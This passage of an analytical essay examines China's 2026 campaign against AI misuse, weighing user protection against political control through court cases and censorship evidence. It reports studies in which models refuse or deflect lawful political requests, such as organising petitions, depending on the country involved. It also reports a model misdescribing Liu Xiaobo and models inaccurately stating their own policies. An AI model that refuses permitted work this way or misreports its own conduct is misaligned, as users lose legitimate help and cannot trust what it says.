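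There is little independent evidence from the campaign period. The most useful is probably the *Southern Metropolis Daily* test of label-removal tools in June, while phase one was still running. It covered only one of the fourteen problems, but it measured whether a control worked, which the official totals do not.

### After September 2

The campaign's four months ended at the end of August, but its formal status was unclear even to the official press. On September 2, the day the CAC published its phase-two totals, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* announced in a headline that phase two had started. The article beneath it, *查处账号4.9万余个！“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作启动* (崔, 2026), reported that 49,000 accounts had already been punished. The likeliest explanation is a careless headline. The opening lines of the CAC's text can be read as announcing the start of phase two, because the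 text gives no start date for the phase and describes the work as recent and continuing.

The CAC's plan to review the results suggests that the campaign is winding down, since agencies write that way when they are moving on to other work. However, the CAC gave no closing date and did not promise a final report.

Enforcement continued through other programmes, such as the November actions on military-themed accounts and altered classics. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a guide for businesses from late October, reports that enforcement had intensified and attributes this to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The end of the campaign therefore changed little for companies that make AI tools, because their duties to file and label remained.

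### Whether the effects last

Chinese authorities use short campaigns in many fields, and the usual criticism is that the problem returns when the inspectors leave. Air pollution is the most familiar example because anyone with an instrument can measure it. Before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Beijing in November 2014, the authorities shut factories and kept many cars off the roads. The sky cleared enough that people joked about "APEC blue", but heavy smog returned soon after the visitors left.

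AI enforcement partly follows this pattern. The CAC listed unregistered models, cloned voices, "one-click undressing" and missing labels in 2025 and again in April 2026, two months after the labelling action that TechNode (2026) reported. The repetition suggests that the first campaign did not solve these problems.

But repeating a campaign against AI misuse is weak evidence that the earlier one failed. The factories around Beijing were the same before and after the 2014 summit. New AI apps and users arrive every week, and a tool that took skill to use in 2025 may need only a one-sentence prompt in 2026. A campaign could permanently remove most existing offenders, and the CAC could still have a longer list of offenders a year later.

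The opposite view is that repeated campaigns gradually build permanent controls, because temporary pressure makes companies install systems that remain in place. The CAC has described its aims in similar terms. In June 2025 it said the next phase of that year's campaign would build a technical monitoring system and standardise penalties. In September 2026 it praised platforms for improving their "routine" governance of AI content, using a word (常态化) that Chinese officials apply to work meant to continue after a campaign. The broadcasting regulator went further and made its one-month action on altered classics permanent.

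This argument seems right about some controls and doubtful about others, depending mostly on cost. A factory owner earns money by restarting production, but a platform saves very little by switching off a filter that already works, and doing so exposes it to the next inspection. Huawei has no strong reason to stop checking whether an AI app has filed, since the check is simple and the filing lists are public. Libraries of faces, voices and banned samples also tend to grow, because adding an entry is easier than deciding that one is no longer needed.

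Human review is more expensive. During a campaign, a platform can assign extra moderators to decide whether a remake of *Journey to the West* is mocking or affectionate. Afterwards, it will probably want them back on other work. It may then leave such decisions to software, which makes more mistakes about tone, or let borderline videos through until the next campaign. Meanwhile, uploaders keep looking for ways around the filters. Beijing's phase-two order to catch "new variants" suggests that uploaders had adapted to the old filters within months, or that officials expected them to.

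WeChat's September count of removed altered classics was about a fifth below the year's monthly average. A jump during the campaign followed by a collapse would have suggested a temporary burst of effort, but this fall was modest. The figure covers only one month on one platform, and the broadcasting regulator was demanding regular reports throughout, so it is probably better evidence about a standing programme than about the CAC's campaign.

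A national AI law might reduce the need for campaigns. On July 31, 2026, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that work on such a law would speed up. A law could set fixed penalties for breaches such as selling label removers, which the labelling measures do not. It would help less with "empty values", because an office that wants platforms to remove such content has to keep telling them what the term currently covers. A campaign with a list of bad examples is a fairly efficient way to do that.

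## User protection and political control

A regulator free to keep redefining "empty values" can respond quickly to new kinds of bad content, but it can also use the term against posts it merely dislikes. Supporters of the campaign talk mostly about fraud victims, children and people whose faces strangers have copied, while critics focus mostly on the discretion that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has given itself.

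The argument that the campaign protects users runs roughly like this:

1. It targets AI content and services that hurt people, such as fake doctors, cloned voices and sexual images made without consent.
2. Most governments try to stop the same harms, so the effort is not peculiar to a one-party state.
3. The campaign therefore protects users.

The argument that it extends political control has one more step:

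1. Some of its categories are vague enough to cover speech that breaks no law.
2. The CAC has used vague categories against such speech before.
3. Users can rarely find out why a platform removed a post, or get it restored.
4. The campaign therefore lets the state remove lawful speech that it dislikes.

The campaign could both protect users and extend political control, and evidence of one doesn't disprove the other. The two arguments conflict only in their stronger versions, in which protection is either the campaign's sole purpose or a pretext.

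### Sorting the fourteen problems

The table groups the notice's fourteen problems by how much a decision about each depends on political or moral judgment. The grouping is approximate, and impersonation or false information could reasonably go in an adjacent group.

| Dependence on judgment | Problem | What an inspector can establish as fact | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Missing registration | Whether the service has filed | The filing tests cover political content |
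| Low | Data poisoning | Whether someone forged or planted data | Which data count as "authoritative" |
| Low | Labels | Presence, size, metadata | Hardly anywhere |
| Low | Misuse for illegal activity | Theft, break-ins, missing consent | Hardly anywhere |
| Low | Open-source models | Identity checks, review procedures | What makes a model "high-risk" |
| Low | Impersonation | Whether the person agreed | When mockery becomes denigration |
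| Low | Water armies | Automation, bulk accounts, fake traffic | Which trending topics are "false" |
| Medium | Training data | Sources, licences, coverage | Which texts are illegal or harmful |
| Medium | False information | Whether an event happened | Whose account of politics or policy is true |
| Medium | Harm to minors | Whether content shows or targets children | Which values are improper |
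| Medium | Rule-breaking products | Counterfeit apps, undressing tools | Whether adult chat and fortune-telling are wrong |
| High | Weak safety and filtering | Whether filters exist | "Deviations in value orientation" |
| High | Violent and vulgar content | What the picture or text contains | How much is too much |
| High | Altered classics and digital swill | Contradictions, factual errors | Whether a remake betrays a work, whether its values are empty or wrong |

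Half of the problem categories depend mainly on facts. The share of removals that depended mainly on facts is unknown because the CAC published no breakdown by category, and a single vague category could account for most of the total.

Some of the judgments are moral rather than political, such as deciding that a horror image is too gruesome for a public feed. Film censors in many democracies make the same kind of judgment. The political judgments mainly concern the values of models, the content of training data, rumours about government, and the treatment of history.

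Some of the factual rules can also serve political ends. Whether a service has filed is a fact, but the filing tests cover "socialist core values". Investigators can use the metadata in labels against someone who mocks an official as easily as against someone who fakes a bank manager's voice.

### The case for protection

The CAC says it aims to promote orderly development and protect users' legitimate rights, and neither aim is openly political. Plenty of evidence also shows that the harms are real, and some of it comes from lawsuits that predate the campaign.

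In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court published eight model cases on AI. In one, a voice actor surnamed Yin sued after a software company turned Yin's recordings into a text-to-speech product. A media company had supplied the recordings and owned their copyright. The court held that this copyright did not include the right to license an AI copy of Yin's voice.

Another case involved two private individuals, surnamed Cheng and Sun, who belonged to the same WeChat group for photographers. Sun used AI to turn Cheng's profile picture into a revealing cartoon and posted it to the group. Cheng objected several times, but Sun kept making such pictures, some showing a figure with three arms, and sent them to Cheng privately. The court ordered Sun to apologize publicly and pay compensation for emotional harm.

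In a third case, a bookkeeping app let users create AI companions, and many based theirs on a public figure surnamed He. The app recommended the character to other users and gave it flirtatious lines. The company argued in effect that users had made the character, but the court held the company liable because the app's design had organised and encouraged this.

Other governments are trying to stop some of the same harms. The February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, the law firm Merits & Tree's AI newsletter, lists a joint statement by 61 data protection authorities on AI-generated images and privacy. The January issue includes investigations by the European Union and Australia's online safety regulator into Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual images and other misuse. These actions overlap with China's campaign on fake nudes and cloned faces, but none of them concerned empty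 values or the dignity of a literary character.

In *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, a report from Renmin University's law school, Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues (2026) describe American regulation as weak and focused on development, and European regulation as strong and focused on safety. They place China on a "middle road" that gives development and safety equal weight. They also treat the existing system as unfinished and recommend clearer rules on new platforms and on who is liable for harmful content.

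The comparison helps a company decide where to launch a product, but it measures how heavily a government regulates, not which speech it restricts. A country could rank in the middle and still ban all criticism of its leaders.

State media also give non-political reasons for some of the vaguer categories. For example, *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026) cites concerns about copyright and young viewers in the case of altered classics.

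Other Chinese writers treat political control as part of protecting the public. An article in the trade magazine Digital Economy (2026) groups data poisoning, manipulated opinion and "ideological infiltration" together as threats to "public opinion security". On this view, a fake product review and an unwelcome political idea are both contamination, and removing either protects the public. The article is not a CAC document, but it shows that someone can sincerely support the campaign as protection and still want it to control political ideas.

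### A broad category in use

The best evidence of how the CAC uses vague categories comes from its two-month campaign against "pessimistic" content in autumn 2025. Within a week, according to Global Voices, platforms had banned four influencers, each with tens of millions of followers:

- Hu Chenfeng had divided consumers into well-off "Apple people" and struggling "Android people".
- Zhang Xuefeng, an education consultant, sold a 17,999-yuan (about $2,530) admissions package and called subjects such as physics a trap for job seekers.
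- Lan Zhanfei broadcast his travels around the world, which critics called hedonistic.
- Fangzhang, a comedian, had bullied a female video blogger and an anti-fraud blogger.

Only Fangzhang's conduct clearly resembles the violence and harassment that the campaign was supposed to stop. The others had expressed opinions, sold advice or shown off. A state television commentary extended the category further to comments such as "stay single and childless for peace of mind".

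A few weeks before the CAC announced its campaign, platforms banned several bloggers who practised "lying flat", which means opting out of competition for careers and money. One of them, known as Xiao A, stayed in hostels for about 400 yuan ($55) a month, slept in internet cafés and often looked cheerful. He accepted no donations. Douyin and Bilibili cited "content violations" without giving details. Analysts nevertheless saw the bans as part of the same effort as the campaign.

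Simon Luo, a public policy professor in Singapore, argued that the plan could backfire because the gloom had real economic causes. Youth unemployment was 18.9% that August. Deleting jokes about unemployment removes a sign of public discontent without reducing unemployment.

The 2025 campaign closely resembles the AI campaign in some respects. In both, the CAC relied on the same platforms and used a category that covered harmful content but was broad enough to include much else. If Xiao A had generated his videos with AI, a moderator could easily have called their values "wrong" under the 2026 notice. But no published case shows a platform using "digital swill" in this way, so the 2025 campaign is evidence only of how the CAC is willing to use such a category.

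Rumour rules carry a similar risk. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly roundup by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), covers two disasters from the summer of the AI campaign. After a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest building, posts about the crash vanished from popular apps. In Guangxi, a dam breach and typhoons killed more than 26 people. The dam had undergone an expensive safety upgrade a year earlier, and WeChat posts questioning why it had failed disappeared. HRIC doesn't connect these removals to the AI campaign, and people can write such posts without AI. The removals still weaken the assumption that platforms take down reports of emergencies only when they are false.

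The same roundup mentions 718 leaked censorship directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020. Platforms may therefore have to follow instructions beyond the published list of fourteen problems.

### Political limits inside the models

HRIC also cites a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China was increasingly building political requirements into its technical standards for AI. Developers must treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, alongside hazards that any country would recognise. The filing standard supports this finding, since it lists subversion beside copyright infringement.

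HRIC tried Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi would not evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or explain what happened on June 4, 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. It suggested changing the subject. It answered in detail when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. A handful of questions can't show how often a model refuses or why.

The most direct evidence linking a CAC campaign to political filtering is the CAC's own report on its 2025 AI campaign. The report, quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), credited companies including 360, a security firm, with better "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". The notice for the 2025 campaign had no heading for political sensitivity. The report is strong evidence that the 2025 campaign had a political component,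 and it makes one more likely in 2026, but the CAC's 2026 statements contain nothing as explicit.

### What the refusal studies measured

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They took their topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

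Some answers were worse than refusals because readers might not realize that anything was missing. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu also tested two innocent explanations and found evidence against both. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, though it should have stayed large if the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious. The language of the question mattered less than where the model came from, but it should have mattered most if censored Chinese training data explained everything.

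ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This could mean that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate just as well. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, summarises the Chinese range as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM and so omits this possible evidence of the rules' effect.

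In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more tightly controlled design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. They then changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

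| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. In one pair, the Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

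Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise support *for* the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support without organising others. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. The models were less selective than those censors, however, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

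Liu and colleagues then asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they recognised critical requests as non-mobilising 95% of the time. So the models could tell criticism from organising but often refused both. This may be because developers, like platforms, risk penalties if they allow too much but risk little by being too strict.

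In Chinese, the gap between China and foreign settings shrank to about 20 points. Part of the change was in how the models avoided helping, since they deflected, for example with heavily qualified advice, in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. A study that counts only explicit refusals would miss these deflections.

When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the extra political caution of Chinese models was not statistically significant. The case for a specifically political pattern therefore depends on the matched requests about different places.

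### Foreign models and the filing system

American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so the filing system may not fully explain the pattern. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models, two from DeepSeek and eight from outside China, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism, including China, and 14% of requests about five places that don't.

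The refusal rate for DeepSeek's V3 model went from 7% to 35%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 showed a larger gap, from 16% to 59%, although Anthropic does not need the CAC's approval to operate in America. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

Training data may explain part of this, because models everywhere learn from Chinese text that has already passed through censorship. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested, using software that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised text with 91% accuracy.

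A model's refusal to answer isn't always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but it counted some responses as refusals when the model just didn't know the person.

Together, the studies make it likely that the filing system contributes to political refusals in Chinese models. The rules require political limits, the CAC checks for them, and Chinese models refuse far more often than most others on those topics. None of the studies separates the effect of filing from the effects of training data or a developer's own caution. Separating them would require something like two versions of the same model, one prepared for filing and one not.

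These three studies provide almost no evidence about the 2026 campaign. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and the Oversight Board ran its tests a month before the notice. Liu and colleagues published in September 2026 but did not compare models before and after phase one. All three studies measured what models would write, but phase two mostly concerned what people post, so a model's refusal to draft a petition doesn't show whether Douyin would delete one.

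### Notice, appeal and court review

Broad categories do less damage if users learn why a platform removed their post and can challenge the decision. In the translation by GMT8 Press, the notice does not require platforms to give users reasons, hear appeals or restore content removed by mistake.

Platforms have their own appeal procedures, but the explanations can be useless. HRIC's July roundup includes an essay by a WeChat blogger who could find no logic in which comments an automated system rejected. In the same month, Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a video about the Party's anniversary by the Communist Youth League, the Party's own youth organization, for a "suspected violation of national policies and regulations". Errors like this suggest that bad software causes some removals that look political, and the affected users usually can't tell which ones.

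The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country and restriction involved. A model's own explanation cannot replace this disclosure because it may be inaccurate. The Board found that some models generated a statement that they avoid criticising any world leader, but then wrote a flyer against a different leader.

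Courts offer users somewhat more protection. In another of the Beijing Internet Court's eight cases, a user surnamed Tang had posted about 200 characters of advice on summer jobs and learning to drive. The platform decided that AI had written the text, hid it for lacking a label, and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform, lost, and sued for breach of contract.

The court accepted that the platform could use software to look for AI content and that users should normally offer some proof of their own work, such as drafts. But people rarely keep drafts of a short, spontaneous post, and the platform controlled the software, so it had to explain the result. It produced only the algorithm's filing record, whose relevance the court could not confirm. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unpersuasive.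 The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed, then withdrew its appeal.

This is a real safeguard, and it applies directly to the campaign's point on labels. It has several limits:

- **Authority.** China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes that such cases guide other courts but do not bind them. The Supreme People's Court had endorsed two of the eight, and Tang's was not among them.
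- **Cost.** Few people will sue over a one-day ban. The platform had to restore one post, which is a small price compared with a penalty from the CAC.
- **Subject.** Whether AI wrote a text is a question of fact. A judge who had to decide whether a video's values were empty would have much less to go on, and might simply defer to the platform or the regulator.
- **Defendant.** Tang sued a company under its user agreement. The court did not review an order from the CAC.

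The limit on suing the regulator matters most for the argument about political control. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue an agency over a specific decision that affects them, but not over a general order. A company can therefore challenge a fine from the CAC, but a user whose video disappears in a platform's "self-inspection" probably can't sue the CAC, because it never made a decision about that video. None of the court's eight cases involves a challenge to the regulator.

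### Which conclusions hold

The argument that the campaign protects users establishes less than its supporters want. Its premises about harm are sound, and the campaign includes rules that could help people like Yin and Cheng. But the campaign protected them only if abuse fell afterwards, and removal totals don't measure that. The comparison with other countries also supports only the items on the list that those countries share.

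The campaign gives the state a means of removing lawful speech it dislikes. This modest claim about political control is better supported than stronger versions of the argument. The notice covers "harmful" information, a vague category that includes lawful speech. The pessimism campaign is evidence that the state has used such categories this way before. Users mostly lack effective remedies, though Tang's case is a partial exception.

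It is unclear whether, or how often, the state used the campaign for political control. The CAC's published examples from phase two include no clear case of political criticism, but the CAC chose those examples itself. Nor is it clear that user protection was a pretext, since a regulator interested only in censorship would have little reason to specify the height of the characters in a label or to pursue sellers of undressing apps.

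User protection can also be separated from political control. Yin and Cheng won under laws on voice, likeness and reputation, and no one had to judge the values of a recording or a cartoon. The CAC could drop "empty values" from its list and still act against cloned voices and fake nudes. Keeping the phrase therefore requires a separate justification, such as evidence that videos with empty values harm viewers.
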